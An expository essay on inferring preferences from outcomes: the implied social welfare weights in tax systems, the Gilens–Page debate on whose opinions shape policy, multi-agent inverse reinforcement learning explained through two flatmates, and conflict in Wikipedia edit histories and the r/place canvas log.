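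Mistaken beliefs about the elasticity of taxable income, which measures how strongly reported income responds to tax rates, are a plausible explanation for a short period. In 1987 the economist Lawrence Lindsey published an influential estimate of more than 1.5 for high earners, about the time Congress cut the top rate from 50% to 28%. Later researchers found much smaller effects and attributed part of his estimate to people moving income from one year to another. The official estimates given to Congress stayed between about 0.1 and 0.4 from 1978 onwards. Lockwood and Weinzierl found no survey that measured what the public believed, so they can't rule this explanation out, but it would have to account for more than 20 years of policy.

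Bastani and Lundberg had better evidence about what politicians believed, because Swedish governments commission reports before they change taxes. The committee that prepared the major tax reform of 1990–91 favoured an elasticity of 0.25 to 0.3, above the 0.2 that Bastani and Lundberg assumed. Politicians who accepted the committee's figure had reason to think that the old top rates were losing revenue, and they did then cut those rates. By 2007, however, the government assumed that hours of work respond with an elasticity of only 0.1. Hours are just one part of taxable income, but if politicians thought the whole response was this small, their weights on top earners in the later years were positive. Whether they knowingly gave up revenue to reduce inequality therefore depends on which official figure they had in mind.

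Political power could also explain the results. Jacobs and colleagues call their figures "political weights" because parties want to win votes and join governments as well as satisfy their own ideals. Middle-income voters are numerous, and in the simplest theories of elections the median voter decides the outcome, so a party that cared most about the poor might still offer the most to the middle. This explanation fits the Dutch pattern well, but others do too. For example, politicians may want low taxes on low wages because they think work is good for people. With this method, that would look like a lack of concern for the poor.

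The Dutch programmes also provide evidence of inertia. Jacobs and colleagues found that the parties' proposals changed the variance of the weights by 2 to 3% for Labour and the VVD, 5% for the Christian Democrats and 14% for the Socialists. Despite the heated campaign, the weights attributed to every party are mostly those of the existing system.

The inverse-optimum method treats the whole tax system as the party's choice, including the rules it left alone. But a party may propose few changes because it likes the existing system, or because it dislikes the system but expects to govern in a coalition or fears the groups that would lose from a reform. Dutch parties have reason to be realistic, since 92% of the measures in the 2012 coalition agreement had already appeared in election programmes. The changes a party proposes are therefore probably better evidence of its preferences than the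 full set of weights the method infers. For instance, the Socialists proposed a 72% tax on income above €213,358, while the VVD wanted to cut the top rate by three points.

Inertia also affects comparisons over time. The 1986 US tax reform cut the top rate sharply but also closed many loopholes. The change in the top rate alone makes Americans seem to have become much more generous to high earners, but Lockwood and Weinzierl suggest that public values may have been stable, and that Congress was repairing a system that had never reflected them well.

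These explanations matter because economists can use the weights to judge other policies. American incomes grew unequally between 1979 and 2010, and Lockwood and Weinzierl calculated how much of the growth people would have given up to have it shared in proportion to their incomes. They got 4.3% using the weights from 2010, and about three times as much using those from 1980. If the recent weights reflect the influence of the rich, economists who use them to measure the harm from inequality would be treating that influence as the public's judgement.

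### Dividing the weights into views and power

Suppose a country has equal numbers of rich and poor people, and its tax system implies that the government gives 60% of its total weight to the rich. If each group has a view about how much the rich should count, and the government averages the two views according to each group's power, very different countries fit:

| | Power of the rich | Weight the rich think they should have | Weight the poor think the rich should have | Result |
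|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is self-interested | 60% | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| Equal power, and the poor give the rich some weight | 50% | 100% | 20% | 60% |
| Everyone agrees | anything | 60% | 60% | 60% |

In *The Welfare of Nations*, Le Grand, Ragot and Rodrigues (2025) try to separate views from power in France and the United States. They first infer each government's weights from its taxes and public debt between 1995 and 2007. They then measure power by voter turnout, which rises with income in both countries. If one income group votes 1.2 times as often as another, they assume that each of its members has 1.2 times as much influence. Finally, they look for the set of views closest to pure self-interest that would produce the government's weights.

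Their weights apply to people's utility, whereas the weights in the earlier studies apply to people's money. An extra euro usually adds more to a poor person's utility, so a government can put a higher weight on a rich person's utility and still prefer to give the euro to a poor one. In the United States, the weights rise steadily with people's productivity. In France, they are U-shaped, with the lowest weights in the middle and the highest at the top. When Le Grand and colleagues converted these utility weights into weights on money, the two countries looked similar, with weights that fell with income except in the top fifth, where they rose.

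They call a view "libertarian" if it gives more weight to richer people and "egalitarian" if it gives more weight to poorer people. By this definition, the American middle class is mostly libertarian and the French middle class is mostly egalitarian. They also simulated an American economy with weights as close as possible to the French ones. The Gini coefficient for wealth, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 100% if one person has everything, fell from 78% to 63%, below the French figure of 68%. Public debt rose from 63% of national income to 299%, so the simulation is better read as a demonstration of how much the weights matter in the model than as a forecast.

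Le Grand and colleagues infer people's views without surveying them, and the estimates depend heavily on assumptions. The five features of the fiscal system that they use place only two restrictions on the weights of ten productivity groups, so they assume that the weights follow a simple curve to get a single answer. Turnout is also an incomplete measure of power because it leaves out lobbying and donations. Le Grand and colleagues considered using donations, but these are too small in France for a useful comparison. If wealthy Americans have more influence than their votes give them, the method will attribute some of that influence to other people's views, making the middle class look more libertarian than it is.

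### Comparing what people want with what they get

Surveys offer a more direct test, because researchers can compare what people say they want with what the government does. From 1992 to 2014, a substantial majority of Americans told Gallup pollsters that upper-income people paid too little tax. In another survey, only about 35% agreed that the political process serves or listens to the average citizen. Lockwood and Weinzierl initially read these answers as signs that the high weights on top earners reflect political bias rather than public values.

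Lockwood and Weinzierl then tested how firm these opinions were by putting Gallup's question to 200 people online, randomly divided into four groups. One group saw no information, another saw how income is distributed, a third saw who pays federal income tax, and the last saw both. People who had seen the tax figures were much less likely to say that upper-income households pay too little. The researchers concluded that the gap between policy and public wishes may be smaller than the Gallup results suggest. With about 50 people in each group, the size of the effect is uncertain. Federal income tax also falls more heavily on high earners than most other American taxes do, so the information may have given some people a misleading picture of the whole system.

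The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page made the same comparison across many policies in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking whether people favoured a particular change in national policy. For each change, they estimated support among people at the middle and the 90th percentile of the income distribution, recorded the positions of major interest groups, and checked whether the government made the change within four years.

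Taken alone, the support of middle-income people predicted policy fairly well, with a coefficient of 0.64. When Gilens and Page added affluent people and interest groups to the same model, its coefficient fell to 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. The coefficient for affluent people was 0.76 and for interest groups 0.56. The government adopted about 18% of the changes that only a fifth of affluent people favoured, and about 45% of those that four fifths favoured. Even proposals popular with the affluent failed more often than not, which is further evidence of inertia.

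Middle-income and affluent Americans mostly want the same things, which complicates the widely publicized view that the result proves ordinary Americans have no influence. The correlation between the two groups' levels of support was 0.78. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien re-examined the same data and found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90% of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and middle-income people 47%. Omar Bashir argued in 2015 that when two groups' opinions are so similar and the surveys measure them imperfectly, a regression can badly underestimate one group's influence.

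Peter Enns argued, also in 2015, that middle-income people are well represented even where they and the affluent differ, because the proposals most popular with one group are usually the most popular with the other. Gilens replied that this is only "democracy by coincidence". If the government listened only to the affluent, middle-income people would still get most of what they wanted, but they would lose it whenever the affluent changed their minds.

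The two sides are partly answering different questions. Enns asks whether policy matches what middle-income people want, and Gilens asks whether their wishes cause it. The near-even record on the 185 disputed questions counts against the claim that the middle has no influence. It doesn't establish equal influence, because many of the disagreements were small and a group can win simply because the government did nothing. The data also limit both arguments, since people at the 90th percentile are well off but not the wealthiest donors, and pollsters rarely ask about issues that never reached the political agenda.

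More recent research suggests that the imbalance is not only American. In *The Rich Have a Slight Edge* (2024), Mikael Persson and Anders Sundell compared opinion with policy across many countries and found that policy matches the views of high-income people somewhat more often than those of low-income people. This small difference is compatible with a large difference in power, since the groups want the same outcome on most issues.

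## What can be learned by watching people act on one another?

Political scientists can compare a law with what people told pollsters, but they rarely see how one group's actions changed what another group did. An observer in a small flat could see this. Suppose the stranger watches Ana and Ben for several months and records what each does with the cupboards, the heaters and the vase, and what the other is doing at the time. He would learn far more than from one look at the kitchen, but there are some things he wouldn't learn however long he watched.

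### Games with a changing state

Researchers usually describe a household like this as a *Markov game*. The game has a set of states, a set of actions for each person, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state based on the current state and everyone's actions. Each person has a reward function, which can depend on the state and everyone's actions, and values later rewards less than immediate ones. A person's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. With only one person, this is the setting of ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

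With two people, Ana's best policy depends on Ben's, and his depends on hers. Many methods therefore assume that the policies form a Nash equilibrium. For every person i, every state s and every other policy π′ᵢ that i could adopt,

Vᵢ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(s; π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

Vᵢ is i's expected total reward from state s onwards, and π₋ᵢ stands for the other people's policies, which stay fixed. Multi-agent IRL starts from policies, or from recordings of behaviour, and looks for reward functions that make the inequality true. The test for coordinated drones instead checked whether a group's behaviour was Pareto-efficient, which an equilibrium need not be.

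Too many reward functions satisfy the inequality. Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, point out that if every outcome is worth nothing to everybody, no one can gain by changing their behaviour, so any behaviour is an equilibrium. Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore study the *feasible reward set*, which contains every combination of reward functions that fits the observed behaviour.

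They illustrate the problem with the stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it, and each can catch a hare alone. Ana and Ben's cupboards have the same structure, with pooling food in place of hunting the stag. Suppose that pooling is worth 3 points to each tenant if both do it, locking is worth 1 if both do it, and both get nothing if only one of them locks. The stranger sees them pool their food every day. If this is an equilibrium, Ana does at least as well by pooling as she would by locking her cupboard while Ben pooled, and the same is true of Ben. Their behaviour tells him nothing else about the payoffs. Freihaut and Ramponi give two other sets of payoffs that fit equally well:

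| Outcome (Ana's payoff, then Ben's) | The real cupboards | First alternative | Second alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pool | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Only Ben locks | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| Only Ana locks | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| Both lock | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |
| Equilibria without randomising | both pool; both lock | both pool | both pool; either one locks alone |

The differences matter once something disturbs the routine. If a quarrel led both tenants to lock their cupboards, the cupboards could stay locked under the real payoffs, but under either alternative each tenant would have a reason to unlock theirs.

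Freihaut and Ramponi consider admitting only reward functions that fit every equilibrium of the real game. But an observer normally sees just one equilibrium, and computing even one is generally intractable. Some researchers accept that more than one reward function may fit. *MA-UITD* (2026) presents a method for finding one compatible reward function per agent, which may not be the true one.

### What mistakes reveal

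The stranger can learn very little from people who never make mistakes. If Ana occasionally makes the mistake of locking her cupboard while Ben is pooling, how often she does it is evidence of how much worse off it leaves her. Game theorists call a situation where everybody responds to everybody else with Boltzmann noise a *quantal response equilibrium*. Machine-learning researchers get the same behaviour by adding a bonus for randomness to each person's reward, which they call entropy regularisation.

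Let x be what Ana gains by pooling instead of locking when Ben pools, and y what she gains by locking instead of pooling when Ben locks. If Ana pools with probability p and Ben with probability q, then

ln[p / (1 − p)] = β × [q x − (1 − q) y]

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds that she pools. On the right is her average gain from pooling, given how often Ben does. In Freihaut and Ramponi's example, one player has a β of 0.5 and the other a β of 1, and they cooperate 78% and 89% of the time. If these players are Ana and Ben, and their payoffs are the same, the stranger has two equations:

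0.89x − 0.11y = 2.58

0.78x − 0.22y = 2.14

The solution is x ≈ 3 and y ≈ 1, which matches the real cupboards and rules out both alternatives. But the calculation requires knowing β for each tenant and assuming that they have the same payoffs. Without that assumption, there are two unknowns for each tenant but only one equation. Even with it, he couldn't solve for x and y if Ana and Ben were equally prone to mistakes and behaved alike, because the two equations would be identical.

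The formula works better when the players' interests are directly opposed. Suppose Ana has cheese in one cupboard, chocolate in another and a single padlock. Each night she locks one cupboard, Ben tries one, and whatever he takes is her loss. This is a *zero-sum game*. Over many nights, Ana locks up the cheese 81% of the time, and Ben tries the cheese cupboard 49% of the time. An observer who modelled Ben alone would conclude that he slightly prefers chocolate. But Ben knows that the cheese is usually locked up. If the cheese is worth c points, the chocolate h, and both tenants have a β of 1, their choices give

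0.19c − 0.81h = ln(0.49/0.51) = −0.04

0.49c − 0.51h = ln(0.81/0.19) = 1.45

so c is about 4 and h about 1. Ben likes the cheese four times as much as the chocolate, and it is Ana's behaviour that hides this.

*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) works out when this succeeds in general. If one player has m actions and the other n, their choices provide m + n − 2 equations. With five actions each, that is eight equations for a table of 25 payoffs. Liao and colleagues therefore assume that every payoff is a weighted sum of a few known features, such as the amounts of cheese and chocolate taken. With d features, the observer can recover the weights if and only if d of the equations are independent, meaning that their coefficient matrix has rank d. The condition fails if Ana and Ben value the cheese and the chocolate equally. Both tenants then choose each cupboard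 half the time, and both equations reduce to c = h, so the observer can't tell whether each food is worth 1 point or 100.

The stranger also has to know β, which sets how noisy the players' choices are. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) covers the case where he doesn't. As with one person's choices, he can't separate β from the scale of the rewards, so a careful player in a game with low stakes looks the same as a careless one in a game with high stakes. Virk and colleagues prove that he can recover both the rewards and the amount of noise if the rank condition holds, the players don't choose every action equally often, and he knows the overall size of the weights. Their method assumes that both players' choices are equally noisy.

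The method assumes that the observer knows the overall size of someone's weights, which is part of what the observer wants to find out, but it is still useful without that knowledge. In a simulated game with 20 actions for each player and eight features, Virk and colleagues gave their program a size that was wrong by a factor of up to ten, and the relative weights it inferred were still accurate. The stranger could therefore learn that cheese matters four times as much as chocolate without learning how much either matters. In games that are not zero-sum, Ana and Ben each have their own unknown scale. If Ana responds more reliably to her payoffs than Ben does to his, she may care more or make fewer mistakes, so the stranger can't tell from this difference who feels more strongly.

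### Does Ben's heater bother Ana?

Suppose the tenants can see each other's choices before they act. The stranger can now look separately at what Ana does when Ben's heater is on and when it is off, instead of averaging over Ben's behaviour. An and Du (2026) give a short proof in *DIML* of what he could learn from this. Under the Boltzmann rule, the ratio of the probabilities of two actions is exp(β × the difference in their payoffs). The stranger can therefore take the logarithm and divide by β to recover the difference in payoff between any two of Ana's actions, for each thing that Ben might be doing. But adding the same number to all of her payoffs whenever Ben's heater is on changes neither those differences nor her behaviour.

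The stranger needs that number to judge the arrangement. The first two columns below show Ana's payoffs in the original prisoner's dilemma, where each tenant pays half the cost of both heaters. In the other two columns, her payoffs are 2 points higher whenever Ben's heater is on.

| | Original: Ben off | Original: Ben on | Changed: Ben off | Changed: Ben on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana off | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
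| Ana on | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |

In both households, Ana gains 1 point by switching her heater on, so she runs it equally often in each, however noisy her choices are. If the same change applies to Ben, both heaters are usually running in both households. In the original household, this is a waste that each tenant would like to end, while in the changed one it is the best possible result for both. The stranger could not tell which household he was watching, however many evenings he spent recording the switches.

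The stranger could learn more if Ana could affect what Ben does later. Suppose she buys him a thick duvet and he then uses his heater less. If the stranger can rule out kindness as a motive, her purchase is evidence that Ben's heater use makes her worse off. Markov games allow for actions like this, which people take to influence what others do later.

### Larger games

Solving equations is practical for two tenants and two cupboards, but the number of combinations of actions grows quickly as tenants are added. With five actions each, three tenants have 125 combinations and ten have almost 10 million. Freihaut and Ramponi's bound on the amount of data their method needs is proportional to this number.

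*Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019) introduced MA-AIRL, a method that avoids listing them. One set of neural networks learns to imitate the recorded agents, and another, which contains a reward function for each agent, learns to distinguish the imitation from the recordings. The method fits each agent's choice to what the others did at the time, which avoids calculating how the whole group would behave. In one simulated test, an agent tried to reach a target while an opponent that didn't know which landmark was the target tried to keep it away. The rewards learned by MA-AIRL had an average correlation of 0.69 with the true ones, compared with 0.45 for an earlier imitation method.

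*Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (Haynam, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) presents a faster method, MAMQL. For each agent, MAMQL learns the value of each action, averaged over what the other agents are likely to do. This splits the problem into one single-agent problem per agent, which an existing method can handle. MAMQL then looks for rewards that would produce those averages.

Haynam and colleagues tested MAMQL in three simulated worlds. In Gems, two agents collect gems of their own colour for 1 point each. They can also collect purple gems worth 6 points each, but only when both are standing on purple gems at the same time. In Overcooked, two cooks make onion soup together. In the traffic world, four cars cross an intersection, earning 2 points for arriving and losing 4 for a collision. The table shows the average return from the behaviour each method learned.

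| Method | Gems, per agent | Overcooked | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expert programs being imitated | 14.42 | 24.3 | 1.72 |
| MAMQL | 13.05 | 13.23 | 1.71 |
| Simple multi-agent version of a single-agent method | 11.45 | 8.48 | 0.31 |
| MA-AIRL | 2.04 | 0.01 | −1.62 |

MAMQL needed 4,000 to 13,000 rounds of play to learn, compared with 31,000 to 45,000 for the simple multi-agent method and about 100,000 for MA-AIRL. In Gems, agents trained with the simple method went only for the purple gems, while MAMQL's agents also picked up gems of their own colour on the way, as a person balancing shared and private goals might. But in Overcooked, MAMQL's agents earned only a little over half as much reward as the experts.

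The experts were programs, and Haynam and colleagues acknowledge that human decisions can have biases the Boltzmann rule doesn't capture. High returns also don't prove that a program has found the right rewards. Many reward functions can produce the same behaviour in the situation where the program learned them, but these functions may lead to different behaviour when the other agents change.

### Changing what the other person does

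Suppose the stranger wants to know only Ben's tastes and can't assume that Ana's are the exact opposite. Ben's choices, made when the cheese has an 81% chance of being locked up, then give the stranger just one equation. Values of 4 for cheese and 1 for chocolate fit it, but so do 8.3 and 2. More nights of the same routine would not show which pair is right, but a different routine could. If Ana locked up the cheese on only half the nights, and Ben knew this, he would try the cheese 82% of the time with the lower values and 96% with the higher ones.

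In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) study games in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds with some noise. They prove that for some games, data from a single leader policy can't guarantee a good decision about what the leader should do next, even if the data is unlimited. Their program instead repeatedly chooses the leader policy whose results should be most informative about the follower's rewards.

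In a simulation of rangers patrolling for poachers, the program's patrols roughly matched or outperformed those of every alternative, including methods that learned from poachers responding to an already ideal patrol. The stranger can't take this approach if he is only watching, but he can look for occasions when one tenant's habits changed for some other reason.

### Kindness and spite

Ana and Ben could both leave their heaters off because neither cares much about warmth, or because each is considerate. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, try to separate the two explanations. They assume that each person acts on

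Rᵢ = rᵢ + λᵢ × (average of the other people's r)

where rᵢ is the person's own reward and λᵢ is their level of altruism. A λ of 0 means that they ignore other people, 1 means that they value others' average reward as much as their own, and −1 means that they value harming others as much as helping themselves.

Suppose Ana values a warm bedroom at €3 an evening, and her heater costs her €2 and Ben €2. If she is considerate, with a λ of 1, switching it on is worth 3 − 2 − 2 = −1 to her, so she usually leaves it off. A selfish Ana who values the warmth at only €1 would also lose €1 by switching it on, so she would behave the same way. Now suppose Ana shares the bill with Chloe, whose employer refunds her half. The considerate Ana would now gain €1 from the heater because it costs Chloe nothing, while the selfish Ana would still lose €1. The stranger can tell them apart by watching Ana with both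 flatmates.

Villin and Dimitrakakis prove a general version of this. Suppose n + 1 people play in groups of n, and the observer sees each of them in at least two groups. The observer can then recover everyone's λ exactly and their own rewards up to a constant. The groups must behave differently enough, which is another rank condition. The proof also assumes that everyone plays a quantal response equilibrium and that the observer knows how noisy their choices are.

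Their practical method relaxes the last two assumptions. It first estimates people's likely policies, then looks for rewards under which those policies are close to the best noisy responses to one another. They tested it in a simulated kitchen with three chefs, two of whom worked each shift. The chefs were selfish or slightly spiteful. In the table, random guessing would give an error of 1.

| Method | Error in altruism | Error in own rewards |
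|---|---|---|
| New method, all three pairs of chefs | 0.008 | 0.016 |
| New method, one pair | 0.076 | 0.225 |
| MAMQL, one pair | 0.080 | 0.330 |

All three methods received the same number of recordings, so using recordings of different pairs helped even though there were fewer of each pair. Villin and Dimitrakakis also used the estimates to program a replacement chef with any chosen level of altruism. They report that if a program fails to distinguish a chef's tastes from the chef's spite, a partner designed to help may get in the way.

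The proof makes some progress on a problem that couldn't be solved from household purchases alone, since the spiteful Ana and Ben bought the same things as the ordinary pair. But it assumes that people know one another's rewards and are equally altruistic towards everybody. If Ana is fond of Ben and can't stand Chloe, she will behave differently depending on which of them she lives with. The model doesn't account for this, so its estimate of how much she likes warmth may be wrong.

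### Inferring the rules

So far the stranger has known the rules, such as how the tenants split the bill, and tried to infer what the tenants want. An and Du reverse the problem. They assume everyone wants the highest payoff and try to recover an unknown rule that turns the group's actions into payoffs. They have in mind systems such as advertising platforms and road tolls, where outsiders can see what people do but not how the system rewards them.

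Suppose the landlord works out heating charges with a secret formula, and the tenants learn about it only from their bills. In An and Du's model, each tenant keeps a score for each action and updates it after every round:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × payoff

The tenant then chooses by the Boltzmann rule, using the scores in place of rewards. The number α sets how quickly recent experience replaces older experience. An and Du's program, DIML, starts with a guess at the formula. It uses that guess to calculate what each tenant would have earned from every possible action, given what the others did. It then updates the tenants' scores, predicts their next choices, and adjusts the formula to make their actual choices more probable. A group that has settled into a routine may try few alternatives, so the period when people are still learning can be especially informative.

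In simulations with up to 300 agents, DIML accurately recovered differences between payoffs, but its predictions of how the agents would behave if they learned differently got worse as the group grew. Those predictions were also poor when An and Du gave DIML incorrect settings for how the agents learn. For road tolls and shared public goods, a program that was given the general form of the rule in advance did better than DIML.

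DIML can confuse taste with rules. If Ana rarely uses her heater because she likes cool rooms, a program that assumes she only wants to save money may infer a hidden charge for heating. A program that takes the rules as given can instead mistake a real charge for a taste for cool rooms. A €1 charge for switching on the heater has the same effect on her choices as valuing warmth €1 less. To tell the two apart, an observer needs to see the bills or find people whose tastes he already knows.

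### A state that several people made

When the stranger first entered the flat, he had no recordings. RLSP deals with a missing history by adding up everything one person might have done. The same idea extends to two people, although this goes beyond what Shah and colleagues tested. If θ_A and θ_B are the weights in Ana's and Ben's reward functions, the probability of the state s₀ is

p(s₀ | θ_A, θ_B) = Σ over histories ending in s₀ of [ p(start) × Π over steps of π_A(a | s) π_B(b | s) p(s′ | s, a, b) ]

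Each history now includes both tenants' actions. Yu and colleagues use a similar product to calculate the probability of a history they recorded. Here we sum the product over all the histories that could have led to the room. A third tenant would add another policy to the product.

Ana's policy, π_A, depends on Ben's weights as well as her own, because how she behaves depends on what she expects him to do. If the program changes its guess about how much Ben likes the vase, it also has to recalculate Ana's policy. Over 20 steps, three tenants with five actions each have about 10⁴² possible joint sequences of actions, compared with 95 trillion for one person. Keeping running totals for each state would again avoid listing them all, but the program would still have to find an equilibrium for every guess at the weights.

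A small version of the dispute over the vase shows what we can and can't learn from the state. Each evening, Ben can try to remove the vase and Ana can guard it, and whoever makes the effort loses 1 point. The vase disappears if Ben tries while Ana isn't guarding it. Both choose at the same time with a β of 1, and neither looks beyond that evening. Because their choices are noisy, they sometimes make an effort for no good reason.

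| Household | Ana's loss if the vase goes | Ben's gain if it goes | Ben tries | Ana guards | Probability that it survives ten evenings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal and opposite feelings | 5 | 5 | 49% | 81% | 0.38 |
| Ben's feelings are stronger | 4.4 | 10 | 62% | 85% | 0.38 |
| Ben likes it, Ana doesn't care | 0 | −1.26 | 13% | 27% | 0.38 |
| Neither cares | 0 | 0 | 27% | 27% | 0.11 |
| Both treasure it | 5 | −5 | 1% | 28% | 0.93 |

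An intact vase is evidence against the household where neither tenant cares about it. It is most probable if both treasure it, so a program that started out considering these five households equally likely would favour that explanation. But an intact vase is just as probable if the tenants fight over it every night as if Ben is mildly fond of it and Ana isn't interested. The extended method can represent a conflict, unlike a program that assumes one occupant, but an intact vase is not evidence of one.

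The state may also fail to show who wants what. If Ana and Ben can both turn the thermostat and differ only in their tastes, swapping their reward functions leaves the probability of every reading the same. The stranger might work out that one tenant likes 18 degrees and the other 22, but not which is which.

A further problem is that a game can have several equilibria. Freihaut and Ramponi rely on noise to leave only one. This works in zero-sum games like the raids on the kitchen, but not always in a stag hunt. If Ana and Ben both have a β of 5 in the cupboard game, they both pool almost all the time in one equilibrium and both lock 99% of the time in another. With the same rewards, the probability of finding both cupboards locked is therefore less than one in a trillion in the first equilibrium and about 98% in the second. To use the formula, the stranger would have to know which equilibrium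 the tenants had settled into, and this may depend on something as accidental as who bought the first padlock.

Goktas and colleagues study a related problem, in which the observer sees only part of the information in each history, such as a group's total behaviour. A final state is an extreme case because it shows only the last moment. Their method searches for payoffs and an equilibrium that would reproduce the observations on average. It predicted later prices in Spanish electricity markets from past ones better than a standard statistical forecasting method did. The stranger has much less data than a price series provides, because there is only one flat to observe.

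Recordings would quickly settle some of these questions. In the household where Ben and Ana have equal and opposite feelings about the vase, Ben reaches for it on about half the evenings, and Ana is usually there to stop him. In the household where he likes the vase and she doesn't care, he reaches for it on about one evening in eight, and she seldom guards it.

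## What evidence besides the final state separates preference from power and accident?

Few homes keep a record of who moved what, but some much larger shared places do. Wikipedia, the online encyclopedia that anyone can edit, saves every version of every article. Reddit, a discussion site, released a log of every change to r/place, a picture that more than a million people painted together in 2017. Researchers can therefore compare the finished page or image with the changes that produced it.

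### Edit wars on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's articles on Benjamin Franklin and on the analogy between Israel and apartheid both contain many *reverts*, in which an editor restores an earlier version and so undoes somebody else's work. Only the second article was the subject of a serious dispute. Yasseri, Sumi and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamics of conflicts in Wikipedia*, looked for a way to tell such articles apart automatically. Editors also revert vandalism, so the researchers counted only mutual reverts, where two editors have each undone the other's work. This removed most of the reverts from Franklin's article and made little difference to the other one. They score an article's controversy as

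M = E × Σ over pairs of min(N₁, N₂)

The sum covers pairs of editors who have reverted each other. N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of edits that the two have made to the article, and E is the number of editors involved in mutual reverts. Taking the smaller of N₁ and N₂ gives vandals little weight, because experienced editors usually get them banned before they have made many edits. The sum leaves out the pair that would contribute most, so that a feud between two people doesn't count as a general controversy.

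Suppose an editor with 500 edits has fought two others, who have 300 and 200, and the one with 300 has also fought a newcomer with 3. Leaving out the top pair, the sum is 200 + 3 = 203, and multiplying by the four editors gives M = 812. Yasseri and colleagues treat an article as controversial if M is above about 1,000, a threshold they chose by comparing scores with human judgements. Ana and Ben's struggle over the vase would score 0 however long it lasted, because it involves only one pair.

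Of the 3.2 million articles in the English Wikipedia in January 2010, about 12,000 scored above 1,000 on M, the measure of conflict used in *Edit wars in Wikipedia* (2011), and fewer than 100 scored above a million. The paper points out that researchers who sample heavily edited or viewed pages will overestimate how much conflict there is. The pace of editing had almost no correlation with M, so an observer has to know who undid whose work to identify conflict.

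Most of the controversial articles either went through one period of conflict and then settled, or never settled. A small fraction alternated between edit wars and calm. A reader who sees only today's text can't distinguish an article that has settled for good from one that is between wars. In a sample of 44 articles about solid facts, wars were about 1,300 edits apart on average, so even a long quiet period may not mean the dispute is over.

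The way disputes ended can help separate preference from power. Yasseri and colleagues read Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss changes, and concluded that debates "rarely conclude on the basis of merit". They usually ended because an outsider intervened, one side visibly outnumbered the other, or people were exhausted. The reading was informal, but it suggests that a stable article can reflect stamina and numbers as much as agreement. In many articles, five pairs of editors accounted for more than half of the conflict for long periods, so the final text may mostly reflect what a handful of people were willing to fight for.

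János Török and colleagues built a model of this process in 2013. Each simulated editor has an opinion and changes the article if the article is too far from that opinion. If the article is close enough, the editor's opinion moves towards it. With a fixed group of editors, the article eventually settles, though this can take an extremely long time. If new editors keep replacing old ones, the conflict can continue indefinitely. A calm article may therefore mean that the editors came to agree, or only that no new opponents have arrived.

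Reverts are an imperfect record of conflict. *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (2018) notes that one of the essays most cited by Wikipedia editors encourages them to make bold changes, revert changes they find unacceptable and then discuss them, so a single revert can be a normal step towards agreement. Editors can also be hostile on talk pages without reverting anything. Talk pages aren't a consistent substitute because customs differ. Yasseri and colleagues found that Hungarian editors generally fought on the article itself, with little discussion. Neither reverts nor talk pages show much about editors who saw the fight and stayed away.

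### A canvas with a complete log

On r/place, each user could change the colour of one pixel every 5 to 20 minutes, on a canvas of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. After 72 hours the canvas was full of flags, logos and portraits. Volunteers then compiled an atlas. According to *Two Ways of Understanding Social Dynamics* (2022), the atlas lists almost 1,500 objects on the final canvas and none from earlier stages.

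The final image doesn't show whether a blue pixel went unchallenged or was repainted a hundred times by its defenders. The share of changes that survived is weak evidence of conflict, because it mostly reflects how many changes were made per pixel. Wu and Silva (2024), in *How Millions Coordinate at Scale*, report that less than 7% of individual changes survived to the end. But users made about 16.6 million changes to a million pixels, and only the last change to each pixel can survive, so the figure could not have been above about 6% in 2017 even if nobody had disagreed. The distribution of changes across pixels is better evidence. Rappaz, Catasta and colleagues (2018), in *Latent Structure in Collaboration*, found that a few pixels were heavily disputed while most changed only a few times, and 4.35% changed just once.

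The log doesn't list teams, so researchers must infer who worked together. Rappaz and colleagues give every user a list of numbers. When someone changes a pixel, the program compares that user's numbers with those of the users who last changed the eight surrounding pixels. It adjusts the numbers until the actual user matches these neighbours better than a randomly chosen user does. People who often paint next to one another end up with compatible numbers, which Rappaz and colleagues interpret as collaboration. But a vandal who keeps painting inside a flag also has its defenders as neighbours, so this method could classify enemies as allies. Wu and Silva reduce the problem by linking users only when they place neighbouring pixels of the same colour.

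Wu and Silva's method also reconstructs groups whose work disappeared, such as one that tried and failed to draw the *Mona Lisa* before a later attempt succeeded. Another group, the Blue Corner, did a great deal of work early on and then lost much of its territory. Nobody has an independent list of failed projects, so the researchers couldn't fully check these reconstructions. They then tried to predict which groups would succeed from features such as their size, start time and range of colours. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the predictions scored 0.09 for the first 48 hours and 0.67 after that. The low early score could mean that luck decided much of the outcome, or that the outcome depended on alliances and negotiations that took place on other sites and aren't in the log.

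A group's area on the canvas doesn't measure how many people liked its picture. Large gaming communities were less active than much smaller ones devoted to a country or to r/place itself. In smaller groups, the typical member also made more changes. A large flag might therefore represent many people who cared a little or fewer who cared a lot. The log records each account's changes, which makes it possible to tell these apart. That became harder in 2023, when accounts working faster than the rules allowed made 17.1% of all changes, compared with 0.3% in 2017. Many of these accounts were probably automated, and a program can repaint a pixel all night with almost no effort from its owner.

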